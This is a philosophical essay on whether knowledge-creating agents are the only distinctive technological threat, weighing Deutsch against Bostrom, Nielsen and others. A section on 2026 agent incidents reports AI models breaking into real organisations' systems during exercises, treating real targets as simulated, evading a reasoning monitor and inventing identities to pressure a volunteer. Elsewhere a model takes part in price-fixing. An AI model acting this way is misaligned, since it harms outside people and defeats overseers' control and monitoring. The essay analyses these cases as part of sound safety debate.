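*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) does support Deutsch on one point, that the danger an invention poses can change with the defences people have. For example, long-range nuclear missiles would be much less dangerous if people had already built an effective shield against them, and a germ that could destroy one population might be harmless to another that is already immune. Nielsen also points out that violence between individuals has gradually declined over the past four centuries, even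 as technology has given people more power to hurt one another.

But some inventions might be ruinous whatever else people knew. If there were a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, the only protection would probably be not to discover it. Nielsen finds this example implausible but worries about tiny machines or organisms that copy themselves and spread out of control. If such inventions are possible, beneficial discoveries cannot protect against every danger.

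Nielsen therefore prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, rather than whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous suffering but could not threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering now lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at a much lower cost. If he is right, the danger from malicious use has been rising, although defences may have improved too.

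### Attack and defence

Choosing between the models requires knowing how well defences work and how soon people can put them in place. Deutsch is probably right that far more people would work on countermeasures than on destruction, but how much this helps depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Suppose that 8,000 people each make one attempt and that defenders stop 99.9 per cent of them. About eight will succeed. If each success destroys a city, civilisation will probably survive. If each releases a virus that could kill billions, one success may be enough to end civilisation, and the chance of stopping all 8,000 attempts is about 0.03 per cent.

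People would not have to identify every attacker if they had a defence that made attacks harmless, such as a good vaccine or clean indoor air. These defences exist for some dangers but may be impossible for others. Bostrom suspects that nothing will ever adequately protect against nuclear weapons.

The defence must also arrive in time. Suppose a dangerous technology will appear in ten years and a complete defence in twenty, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster in each year between. The table shows what happens if people speed up one or both.

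| What people speed up | Danger appears | Defence appears | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 9.6% |
| Both, to twice the pace | Year 5 | Year 10 | 4.9% |
| Only the dangerous technology | Year 5 | Year 20 | 14.0% |
| Only the defence, by five years | Year 10 | Year 15 | 4.9% |

The second row is a version of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 argument, which Clancy describes. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and become more willing to pay for safety. Faster growth may therefore be safer overall even if it makes each year more dangerous, because people can afford good protection sooner. In the table, this benefit would disappear if the faster pace also doubled the yearly danger to 2 per cent. The economist Charles Jones had earlier modelled a similar shift towards safety. There is some evidence for this shift in rich countries, which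 have been putting a growing share of their research and spending into health, but this doesn't show that they are preparing for rare disasters.

Nielsen thinks the third row is often more realistic, because people make discoveries faster than societies can agree on how to respond. Companies have a strong incentive to prevent harms that their customers notice quickly. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years. Companies do much less about harms that take decades to appear or affect people who aren't their customers, as with asbestos and air pollution. Protection from these harms depends on laws, inspections and other collective measures, which can be slow and expensive. People have been lighting fires for thousands of years, and the United States still spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014. Nielsen's greatest worry about superintelligent AI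 is that it could find new dangers ten or a hundred times faster while institutions continue at their present speed. But he doesn't measure how far defence usually lags behind, and he thinks people dealt with most past problems well enough as they arose.

Slowing all research would delay cures as well as dangers. Bostrom accepts that this delay matters greatly to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, because better technology might prevent the ageing and disease that are killing them. Clancy tries to weigh the benefits of research against its harms. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. If new biological dangers could not end civilisation, he thinks faster science would be worthwhile as long as those dangers killed less than about 0.15 per cent of the population in an average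 year. That is 12 million people a year at today's population, and the forecasts he considers best are much lower.

The answer is less clear if the dangers could end civilisation. Clancy uses forecasts from the 2022 tournament, in which the specialists' estimates of the yearly extinction risk were about 140 times the superforecasters'. On the specialists' figures, faster science does more harm than good in one version of his model if the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. On the superforecasters' figures, only someone who valued the distant future extremely highly would want to hold science back. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates. The result depends heavily on the probability of extinction, which is the kind of number that Deutsch thinks nobody can know.

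### Protective technologies first

In the table above, people gained as much by speeding up the defence alone as by doubling the pace of everything. This is the idea behind Bostrom's differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if people will eventually invent everything possible.

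Bostrom would support better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better air filters, for example, but would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bomb material easier to produce. Researchers sometimes defend such work by saying that somebody else will do it anyway. He answers that work with no effect on when the discovery comes is a waste of money, and that bringing the discovery forward by even a month could matter.

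In a 1955 passage that Clancy quotes, John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, doubted that anyone could separate harmful techniques from useful ones, because the two lie so close together. He thought that secrecy in military science lasted perhaps five years at most. But five years would help greatly if people used them to build a defence, and Clancy thinks such a delay could be especially valuable if AI is about to transform research.

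A technology can also protect one country while threatening another. During the Cold War, both superpowers wanted to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so that neither would gain by attacking first. Missile submarines suited this purpose because they were hard to find. Missiles in hardened silos could also survive an attack, but a country with enough of them might destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike. Air filters are a safer investment because they are hard to use in an attack.

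People can favour protection only if they have some idea of which technologies are dangerous. Bostrom admits that his principle makes no sense if nobody can tell this beforehand, and suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour. Ćirković wants researchers to go further and map possible technologies, including those that known physics allows but nobody can build yet. He thinks anyone who calls this impossible has to prove it. Popper's argument provides part of the proof, because nobody can map a technology that depends on an idea nobody has had. But the map could include mirror bacteria, since biologists can already work out why they would be dangerous.

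Postponing a danger can help even when nobody knows what the defence will be. Deutsch tells a story, part of which appears in New York Moves, about a condemned prisoner who gains a year by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. In that time he might escape, change the king's mind or learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk. He can't know today which idea will save him, so he shouldn't plan as if he will never have one. Deutsch uses the story to support optimism, but the prisoner's optimism is reasonable only because he has delayed the execution.

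## Are knowledge-creating agents the only distinctive threat?

The prisoner in Deutsch's story has reason to hope because he may yet think of something that nobody has foreseen, and his jailer has to worry for the same reason. Someone who keeps a tiger can study tigers and build a strong enough cage, but a prisoner can study the cage himself and may find a way out that his jailer did not foresee.

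The best case for Deutsch's claim that only agents that create knowledge pose a distinct kind of threat rests on how they respond to defences. Somebody who understands why a defence works can look for a way round it, and nobody can predict which way they will find. An asteroid doesn't react when astronomers find it, and if engineers push it aside, it stays on its new course. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a podcast interview with Harris (2016), Deutsch gave the example of astronomers who search for alien life and would open a bottle of champagne if they found any. Predicting when the cork will leave the bottle requires knowing whether there is life on another planet, and measuring the pressure of the gas is little use. Deutsch concludes that people, unlike anything else, may be affected in what they do by anything in the universe.

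In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch contrasts people with machines that have a fixed goal. Programmers have improved chess engines by confining the engines' search ever more narrowly to moves likely to win. An AGI in his sense could also learn to win at chess, but it might decide mid-game to play for the most interesting position, or refuse to play at all. A chess engine can't have such ideas. Someone who loses every game to it can still switch it off, because the engine searches only moves on the board.

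### Dangerous, unpredictable, or a person?

The claim is easy to confuse with three others: that such agents are the most dangerous things, that they are unpredictable in principle, and that they are moral persons. These properties often occur separately.

| | Could kill millions | Unpredictable in principle | Morally a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large asteroid | Yes | No | No |
| A new strain of influenza | Yes | Partly, because it evolves | No |
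| A program that does the opposite of whatever anyone tells it that it will do | No | Yes, for anyone who has to announce the prediction | No |
| A newborn child | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dictator with nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Deutsch grants that it is hard to predict what an ordinary AI will do without running it. He thinks an AGI has the further property that nobody can prove from its initial state what it "won't eventually think". But some very simple programs have a similar property, so this kind of unpredictability is not enough to make something a person. A program of a few lines can test one number after another for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, and print the first it finds. Proving that the program will never print anything would mean proving the conjecture. Turing's 1936 result implies that no method can answer such questions for every program.

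A machine's moral status does not depend on how dangerous it is, since even a harmless machine could suffer. Pinker told Walker that a machine might solve problems brilliantly without feeling anything, and he doubts that anyone could ever find out whether it did. Deutsch replied that the brain only computes. He thinks a patient would notice nothing if surgeons replaced the brain's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job. Pinker answered that an outside observer would notice nothing, but the patient's experience might fade as it does when falling asleep. If Pinker is right, it may not be wrong to switch the machine off, but a machine that feels nothing could still design a weapon.

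### Why Deutsch thinks AGIs would be our equals

Deutsch calls an entity that can create any explanation that can be created a universal explainer. He thinks humans are universal explainers, and that AGIs would be too. His argument, much of which he explained to Patel, in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview, goes roughly as follows:

1. The brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run.
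2. The only hardware limits on human thought are therefore speed and memory. People could overcome both by adding to their brains the same technology that makes machines fast.
3. Some people suspect that aliens or AGIs could have concepts that we can never grasp, as apes can't grasp quantum mechanics. If this took special hardware, the hardware would still be a kind of computer, and a universal computer could imitate it.
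4. All thinkers create explanations in fundamentally the same way, by guessing and then criticising their guesses.
5. Humans can already do this without limit, so no other mind can have a greater reach.

The last step is the most doubtful. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level in a literacy survey, and asked whether they could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, except for people with severe brain damage, what they lack is software. He compared them to Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but not enough to learn it. Patel was not persuaded, partly because identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores. Even if Deutsch is right, what people could do in principle may be a poor guide to what they will do in a lifetime.

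Deutsch then argues that AGIs with the same reach as humans would be equally dangerous. If they think as we do, they will have culture, morality and a capacity for disobedience, so they are people and will be dangerous "exactly as humans are". He told Harris that it is racist to think they would be more dangerous, but he also said that people might need to misuse knowledge only once to end the whole human project.

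Deutsch's safeguard is to give AGIs full rights and raise them as members of an open society. Such a society can tolerate creative people because its traditions of criticism, as Popper called them, let people challenge rulers and ideas without destroying everything else. Deutsch told Walker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society, which would be 80 people in a world of eight billion. Deutsch thinks we could do even better with AGIs, partly because their makers will know that they are doing something new.

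### Evolution creates knowledge too

Deutsch thinks that evolution, as well as people, creates knowledge. He told Harris that the pattern of a gene's DNA is knowledge even if no one knows it. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest avoids trees it has never seen, and Deutsch attributes this to the vast amount of knowledge in the wolf's genes. Evolution created that knowledge by varying genes and keeping the variants that worked.

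When doctors use a new antibiotic, bacteria often evolve resistance to it, and nobody may have foreseen how. Germs can therefore adapt to a countermeasure without being able to explain anything, so they don't fit neatly in the same category as asteroids.

But evolution has a weakness that people can exploit. Suppose that one bacterium in 100 million resists a certain drug. An infection of ten billion bacteria will contain about a hundred resistant ones, which will survive the treatment and multiply. If doctors give two such drugs at once, and resistance to each arises independently, only one bacterium in ten million billion will resist both, so the chance that the infection contains one is about one in a million. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs together. A person who wanted to defeat both drugs could find out how each one works and design a bacterium to resist the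 pair. *Error-Correction for AI Safety*, by Aliman, Elands and colleagues, describes this difference as a degree of "sightedness". Human inventors usually have some idea of what they are looking for, while evolution has no goal.

The history of smallpox supports Deutsch here. The virus never evolved a way round vaccination, and people eradicated it after nearly two centuries of using essentially the same defence. But smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. A threat that can't create explanations may be easier to defeat in the end and still do more harm than most threats that can.

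### Weapons and accidents

Deutsch himself writes that the existential dangers from the growth of knowledge now come from weapons in the hands of the enemies of civilisation. The enemies are people, but the weapon largely determines how much damage they can do. A murderer with a knife may be just as creative as one with an engineered virus. A government that makes the virus harder to obtain reduces the danger without having to predict what murderers will think of next.

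Some disasters involve no adversary, only people who misunderstood the physics or chemistry of what they made. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons didn't want to damage the ozone layer, and the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb didn't want a bigger explosion than they had planned. Deutsch can point out that such hazards, unlike adversaries, don't adapt once people understand them. Chlorine kept reacting with ozone in the same way after Molina and Rowland explained the reaction. This helps people who have time to learn from the first disaster, but someone who released a mirror bacterium might not have that time.

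Aliman and colleagues accept much of Deutsch's distinction but reject using it to rank dangers. They divide all systems into two types. Type II systems can ask what would have happened if they had acted differently, and why. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) define them more precisely as systems that consciously create and understand explanatory knowledge, and say that humans are the only known example. All other systems are Type I. A Type I system can't betray anyone, because betrayal requires intention, but a badly designed one may behave as if it had. Aliman and colleagues hold that Type II systems are not inherently more dangerous, and that Type I systems can also cause existential risks. They worry most about a capable Type I system deliberately built to do harm, perhaps on a global scale.

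They also think the two types present opposite problems, which they call the AI safety paradox. People can control a Type I system fairly easily, but it doesn't understand enough to share their values. A Type II system could understand human values deeply and might come to share them, but nobody could control it.

### The AI agents of 2026

In 2026, several AI agents behaved in ways that make Type I systems look less controllable than this. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to find information hidden on a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

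Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond the exercise or tried to conceal what they did. In the case that worried it most, the model looked for a way round every obstacle it met, while repeatedly stating in its written reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers later replayed parts of the episode with added evidence that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had seen no signs of such serious misbehaviour in its tests before release.

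*Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a separate incident in July. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. One agent invented identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of trying to complete the task, and admitted that it had not anticipated how far the agents would go. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of any resulting harm.

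Deutsch would not regard these agents as people. He told The Spectator that existing language models are not the way to AGI, and compared those who see them as human-like to people who anthropomorphise their pets. Whether such models create any knowledge is a separate question. But if he is right that they are not universal explainers, a system does not have to be one to respond to obstacles in ways its makers did not foresee. It can get past a particular defence by finding one thing the defenders missed, which doesn't require unlimited reach.

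A defender of Deutsch could reply that these were ordinary engineering failures with ordinary remedies. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Both organisations had also switched off some of their usual safeguards for the tests. In a simulation of the worst of Anthropic's incidents, the model involved was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

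This is a fair reply, and it fits Deutsch's comparison with safety standards for driverless cars. But the comparison has limits, because those standards don't have to account for a car that invents a false identity. Monitoring a model's reasoning is one remedy, but Anthropic found that a monitoring system it tested would have missed the worst incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated and the model's actions as harmless.

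### Speed and copies

Even if AGIs could understand only what humans can, they might understand it much sooner. Harris asked Deutsch to imagine artificial teenagers who think a million times faster than their parents, and so could do about 20,000 years of scheming in a week.

Deutsch answered that they would have thought for one year before they had thought for 20,000, and would want to take us along with them. If they were only a few years ahead, we could adopt the ideas that were better than ours and dispute the rest. He also expects slower versions of the technology to arrive first, and people to use them to speed up their own brains.

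Whether this works depends on how gradually the machines get faster. If they begin at human speed and double it every year, they will take 20 years to become a million times faster, which leaves plenty of time for argument. But if somebody switches on a machine that is already a million times faster, it will do a year's worth of thinking in its first 32 seconds. People also need a way to keep up. Harris worried that building a superhuman AI might be easier than connecting one to a brain, and Patel doubts that people can easily expand their brains' speed and memory. Deutsch called Harris's scenario a bit implausible but didn't claim it was impossible.

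He gives a better reply in his conversation with Pinker. A machine trying to improve its own hardware has to do experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. Pinker made a similar point about medicine, where researchers have to wait for the results of clinical trials. The need for experiments would slow the discovery of new drugs and chips, but it would do much less to slow a machine that was writing software or planning how to deceive someone, because these tasks need few physical experiments.

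*The Beginning of Infinity* claims more than the argument about reach supports. Deutsch writes that "in every important sense, humans and AIs will never be other than equal" (quoted by a reader below Häggström (2022), *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*). Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that military power is an important sense, and that people have many shortcomings now, whatever they could achieve in principle. He adds that, by Deutsch's reasoning, he could not lose at chess to Magnus Carlsen, since they are both universal explainers.

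The reader correctly objected that Deutsch never said humanity couldn't be wiped out, and Deutsch has often said that nothing guarantees our survival. But Häggström's example refutes the claim about every important sense. Given enough years, Häggström might come to understand everything Carlsen knows about chess, but he would still lose a game played today.

Another difference is that an AGI can be copied. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that society couldn't punish an AGI because it could restore itself from a backup. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware and a share of the original's possessions, so copies are expensive and courts could impose fines. He compares an AGI that uses a copy to escape punishment to a gangster who sends minions to commit crimes and take the blame, which the law already has ways to deal with.

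Hardware costs may not limit a rich owner much, however. If the hardware for one AGI cost $10,000, a million copies would cost $10 billion, which a large company or a government could afford. Raising a million people takes about twenty years and produces a million different people. If one child in 100 million becomes a serious danger, a million children will probably include none. But a million copies of one AGI would all begin with the same ideas, so if one began with a dangerous idea, they all would. An open society corrects mistakes because its members disagree, and copies might disagree much less, at least at first.

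### Would rights protect humans?

Deutsch wants humans to give AGIs rights, but if AGIs became much more powerful, it would matter more whether they respected our rights. *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), an interview with the chief of staff of a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, discusses whether property rights would give AIs a reason to respect ours. One might hope that AIs with property would want to preserve the system that protects it.

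The British settlers in Tasmania, also discussed in the interview, are a hard case for this hope. They had property rights, courts and a tradition of political argument. They had the same human capacities as the Aboriginal Tasmanians, so in Deutsch's terms both were equally universal explainers. Within about thirty years of the first settlement in 1803, violence and disease had reduced the Aboriginal population from several thousand to a few hundred at most. The settlers could take the land without endangering property rights among themselves.

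Deutsch could answer that the settlers did wrong because they denied the Tasmanians the rights they claimed for themselves, which is what he wants people to avoid doing to AGIs. He is right, but the Tasmanians, as the weaker side, could not have prevented this wrong by recognising the settlers' rights more generously. Giving AGIs rights might still remove one motive for a revolt, and if AGIs are people they should have rights anyway.

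It isn't obvious, either, that people who give an AGI certain values have enslaved it. Deutsch thinks it would be as wrong to make an AGI that can't help playing chess as to raise a child who can't choose a path in life. Häggström suspects that a similar argument would forbid parents to raise their children to share their values. He thinks all our goals come from genes, upbringing and other influences we didn't choose, and he is quite happy with his own. Raising a child may differ from enslaving an AGI in that a well-brought-up child can later reject what its parents taught it. If so, people could give an AGI good values without wronging it, provided it could change its mind, but they would have no guarantee that it would keep those values.

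### Does better understanding bring better morals?

Deutsch's confidence also depends on his view that morality is a kind of knowledge. He told Harris that no creative mind could judge everything by one basic goal, such as making paper clips, as machines do in many stories about dangerous AI. People are born with desires but soon begin to criticise and change them. Some choose celibacy, and some learn to enjoy jumping out of aeroplanes despite an inborn fear of heights. In his view, an AGI would start with the moral ideas of the society that made it, because it would have no others, and would change them only when it thought it had found an improvement.

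Pinker's view that goals are separate from intelligence goes back to the philosopher David Hume. Writers on AI risk call it the orthogonality thesis, and they usually conclude that a very intelligent machine might have terrible goals. Pinker concludes that its goal might always be to serve us. Both conclusions are consistent with the thesis, which covers the possible combinations of intelligence and goals but doesn't predict which one somebody will build.

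Deutsch replied that a creative machine must be able to change its values. His imaginary machine of 1900 has to find a way to generate electricity, so it must decide whether to pursue steam, chemistry or sunlight. If it can't revise its ideas about what is worth pursuing, it will eventually reach a dead end.

This shows that the machine must be able to change its plans, but not that it must be able to give up the aim of generating electricity, since it can judge every plan by that aim. The parachutist example is also inconclusive. Fear of heights helps people stay alive, and someone who trusts a parachute can drop the fear and keep the wish to live. Celibacy is a better example for Deutsch, because a celibate person rejects an inborn desire. So human goals can change deeply, but it would take a further argument to show that every creative mind must be able to change all its goals.

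A mind that can change its goals may also change them for the worse. Deutsch describes earlier societies that burnt people for heresy while crowds applauded, and thinks that prehistoric cultures were even more oppressive. By his account, all of these people were universal explainers. They took thousands of centuries to improve, and he credits the improvement to rare institutions that encouraged criticism, not to creativity alone.

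Deutsch's account of prehistory also weakens his claim that a creative being can't be obedient. He thinks children in prehistoric cultures used great creativity to learn language and customs, and that their elders then made them psychologically unable to deviate. So on his account, creative people obeyed for a very long time. Deutsch would say that they invented almost nothing, so a company that treated AGIs this way would not get the inventions it wanted. But the company would also avoid a slave revolt, at least for a while.

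An agent can also know that something is wrong and do it anyway. Anthropic reports that one of its models took part in price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. Deutsch would probably deny that the model understood what it had said, but this objection is harder to make about the many people who do things they know to be wrong.

Harris asked whether any deep principle prevents someone from building a machine that destroys us in pursuit of paper clips. Deutsch said no. He said society has imperfect ways of correcting such errors, and he thinks similar things have happened many times. He agreed that universality is a claim about what must be so, while a good outcome is only something we can achieve if we "play our cards right". On this view, people have to work for moral convergence.

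### Can anyone promise that an AGI will be benign?

If nobody can prove what an AGI won't eventually think, nobody can prove that it won't decide to kill people. Yet Deutsch makes confident forecasts about what AGIs will want. In the passage quoted below Häggström's post, he writes that superfast AIs will never search billions of documents creatively for meaning, because they won't want to do this any more than humans do. He also writes that people will avoid the "robot apocalypse" by ensuring that everybody, human or artificial, has full rights and belongs to the same culture. Both forecasts are about the future ideas of minds that don't exist yet, and Deutsch would normally call such forecasts prophecies.

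He can again reply that he is relying on a good explanation, in this case of why members of open societies are mostly peaceful. Nobody can prove that a newborn baby won't become a murderer, but we can explain why most people don't.

It is unclear whether that explanation would also apply to AGIs. We have seen billions of children grow up, but we have never observed an AGI. Children also inherit much more than the ability to think, including some capacity for pity, shame and affection. If people are peaceful mainly because they understand good reasons to be, an AGI that understood the same reasons might be peaceful too. But if inherited feelings are partly responsible, an AGI might need something similar, and its makers would have to know how to provide it. Deutsch thinks that people overwrite their inborn desires so thoroughly that inheriting them hardly matters, but nobody has yet been able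 to test this idea on a mind that began without such desires.

Anyone who is certain that an AGI would be hostile has the same problem. They can't prove that it will never come to value human life, and they have no more examples to learn from than Deutsch has. They can still argue that hostility is possible and would be disastrous, which is enough to justify some care.

Popper judged political institutions by whether they let people remove bad rulers without violence, which doesn't require anyone to know beforehand who will rule well. A society could treat AGIs in the same way by restricting what any one person, human or artificial, can do while leaving everyone free to think. Although a government can't predict what a clever enemy will come up with, it can know that someone without plutonium or enriched uranium can't build an atomic bomb, at least until somebody discovers an easier way to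 make one.

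## Do present AI systems create new knowledge?

Many people who use Popper's argument to dismiss the dangers of AI also claim that present AI systems only recombine what people already know. If they are right, these systems cannot be the inventive adversaries Deutsch has in mind, and existing human knowledge limits what they can do. Popper's argument can't settle whether they are right, because this is a factual claim about how particular machines work, and it was easier to defend in 2024 than at the end of 2026.

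### The case that AI only recombines

Velthoven and Marcus (2024), in *Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science*, defend the claim in detail. Velthoven is a tax specialist and Marcus works on AI for cancer care. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Popper denied that people derive theories from observations. Somebody has to guess a theory first, and observations can then only refute it. Seeing another white swan doesn't even make it more probable that all swans are white.
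2. Engineers train an AI model by showing it many examples and adjusting it until its outputs match them. If nearly all the dogs in the training pictures are sitting on grass, the model may treat any green background as a sign of a dog.
3. Language models learn in a similar way, by filling in missing words, so they produce text that resembles the text they learned from.
4. A new idea may resemble nothing that came before. Newton explained gravity as a force, but in Einstein's theory there is no such force, only curved spacetime.
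5. AI is therefore an instrument, like an advanced typewriter, and only people create new explanations.

Some readers of Deutsch and Brett Hall add that Darwin didn't derive evolution from beak measurements. If exposure to data were enough for creativity, they argue, we would already know how to produce people like Einstein. They compare the hope that a mind will emerge from a larger model to the old belief that maggots arise spontaneously from meat.

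This argument is weak because it concerns where a model's ideas come from, which didn't matter to Popper. Velthoven and Marcus themselves explain that he allowed a theory to come from anything, including a hunch. The standard is whether the theory solves a problem and survives criticism. Evolution meets this standard without understanding anything, and a machine might too, by making many guesses from old material and discarding those that fail a severe test.

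Training also involves more than imitation. In an interview for the podcast *Strange Loop*, the entrepreneur Joel Hellermark reminded Deutsch of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward and may go beyond what people already know. Deutsch agreed that AI could greatly speed up progress, as printing and the internet did. He said language models had perhaps doubled his writing speed. But he thinks they are going in "almost the opposite" direction from AGI in his sense.

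Velthoven and Marcus add that even if an AI produces a literal explanation, a human user has to recognise it as one. If this is a condition for creating knowledge, no machine output could refute their claim, which is a problem for followers of Popper, who held that theories should be open to refutation. The condition is also hard to reconcile with his view that an unread book can contain knowledge.

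### Altman's question

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a test to Deutsch on 24 September 2025. According to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Altman was collecting an award at the publisher Axel Springer in Berlin. His host asked about his favourite book, Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, then surprised him by putting Deutsch on live from Oxford.

Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that in a few years a model called GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics. The model could also tell the story of how it did this, including which problems it had been thinking about and why it had chosen them. It "still just looked like a language model output", as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*, but it really had solved the problem. Deutsch agreed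 that this would convince him.

According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch later said he thinks we know that people are general intelligences by telling their stories. He says human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not about turning prompts into output. By this standard, a machine that solved quantum gravity because somebody told it to would not qualify as a general intelligence.

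On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch gave a different answer to the question of what would be a sign of AGI. He said the sign would be a published theory of what general intelligence is and how to program it, rather than anything in the machine. Such a theory can't be necessary if GPT-8's achievement would be enough, because people could then recognise an AGI without knowing how it works. Perhaps Deutsch meant only that he expects the theory to come first.

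### Three results from 2026

Nobody has solved quantum gravity, but AI systems have solved other problems that had defeated people for years.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a solution in which this happens. A smooth outside force acts on a fluid that is initially at rest. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches out, and its centre shrinks and speeds up without limit, although its energy stays finite.

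About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, using a model that OpenAI had not released. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that people still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove.

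OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. When the agents settled a related question about fluids without friction, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to work from. They also had an AI tool collect the most useful ideas from each group of agents and used them to guide the other groups, including the one that succeeded.

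The agents also depended on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to build a flow with a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, from an endless series of well-behaved layers. But the outside force they needed was not smooth, so their solution didn't qualify for the prize. The remaining task was to build a similar series with a smooth force.

Credit for this step is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and several AI models. He alleges, according to Scientific American, that OpenAI turned to the outside force after hearing about their work. OpenAI denies having seen the work. In its announcement, it said that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it did not rule this out. *Why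 would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reports in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

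In December another unreleased OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture was that any smooth space that can be matched continuously with the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³. The function is smooth and pairs each number with exactly one number, but its inverse is infinitely steep at zero, so this pairing isn't smooth in both directions, although others are. To refute the conjecture, the model had to find a space that can be matched continuously with the sphere, but never by a pairing that is smooth in both directions.

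It did so with invariants, which are quantities that must be equal if two spaces match smoothly. The model gave two proofs. One counts objects called monopoles, and Lean has accepted it with only the standard axioms and no missing steps. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined. Morrison (2026) has started a project to put the second proof into Lean, and in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* invites readers to set their own AIs to work on it.

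The third result is about the past. Much of the web's security relies on elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. The cryptographer Valsorda explains that some of the numbers defining each curve come from scrambling an arbitrary starting number, or seed. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds, and some people suspected it of choosing them to create a secret weakness. Schneier (2023) reports in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that Jerry Solinas, who had apparently generated the seeds, tried to reconstruct them but had forgotten the phrase he used.

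There was no such phrase. Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) that one of its models had found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the clock, which makes a secret weakness much less plausible. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

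### Are the results new?

These results are new knowledge. Nobody had known that a smooth force could make the Navier–Stokes equations break down, that the four-dimensional conjecture was false or where the seeds came from. Even if OpenAI's agents benefited indirectly from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, the pair had only an unverified proof of a somewhat easier version of the Navier–Stokes problem at the time.

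Human scientists also recombine existing knowledge. Molina and Rowland discovered the threat to the ozone layer by combining data that other people had published, and every mathematical proof combines axioms and earlier results. The Navier–Stokes proof extended a human strategy, and one of the Poincaré proofs used a human invention, but if relying on earlier work in this way meant that a result was not new knowledge, almost all human discoveries would be excluded too.

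By Popper's definition, the results are clearly knowledge. They solve problems, and it is hard to think of more severe criticism than a computer check that rejects a proof if a single step fails. Present systems therefore do more than repeat or rearrange what people know, unless "rearrange" is defined so broadly that it also covers most human discoveries.

### Are they explanations?

The evidence is mixed. On *Strange Loop*, Deutsch contrasted mindless work, such as adding 357 to 753, with gardening. The sum has a well-defined goal, while a gardener has to keep guessing what the garden should be. All three 2026 problems had well-defined goals, so Deutsch could say they resemble the sum. But anyone can add two numbers by following a rule, and nobody had a rule for solving Navier–Stokes, so the agents had to find a strategy as well as carry it out.

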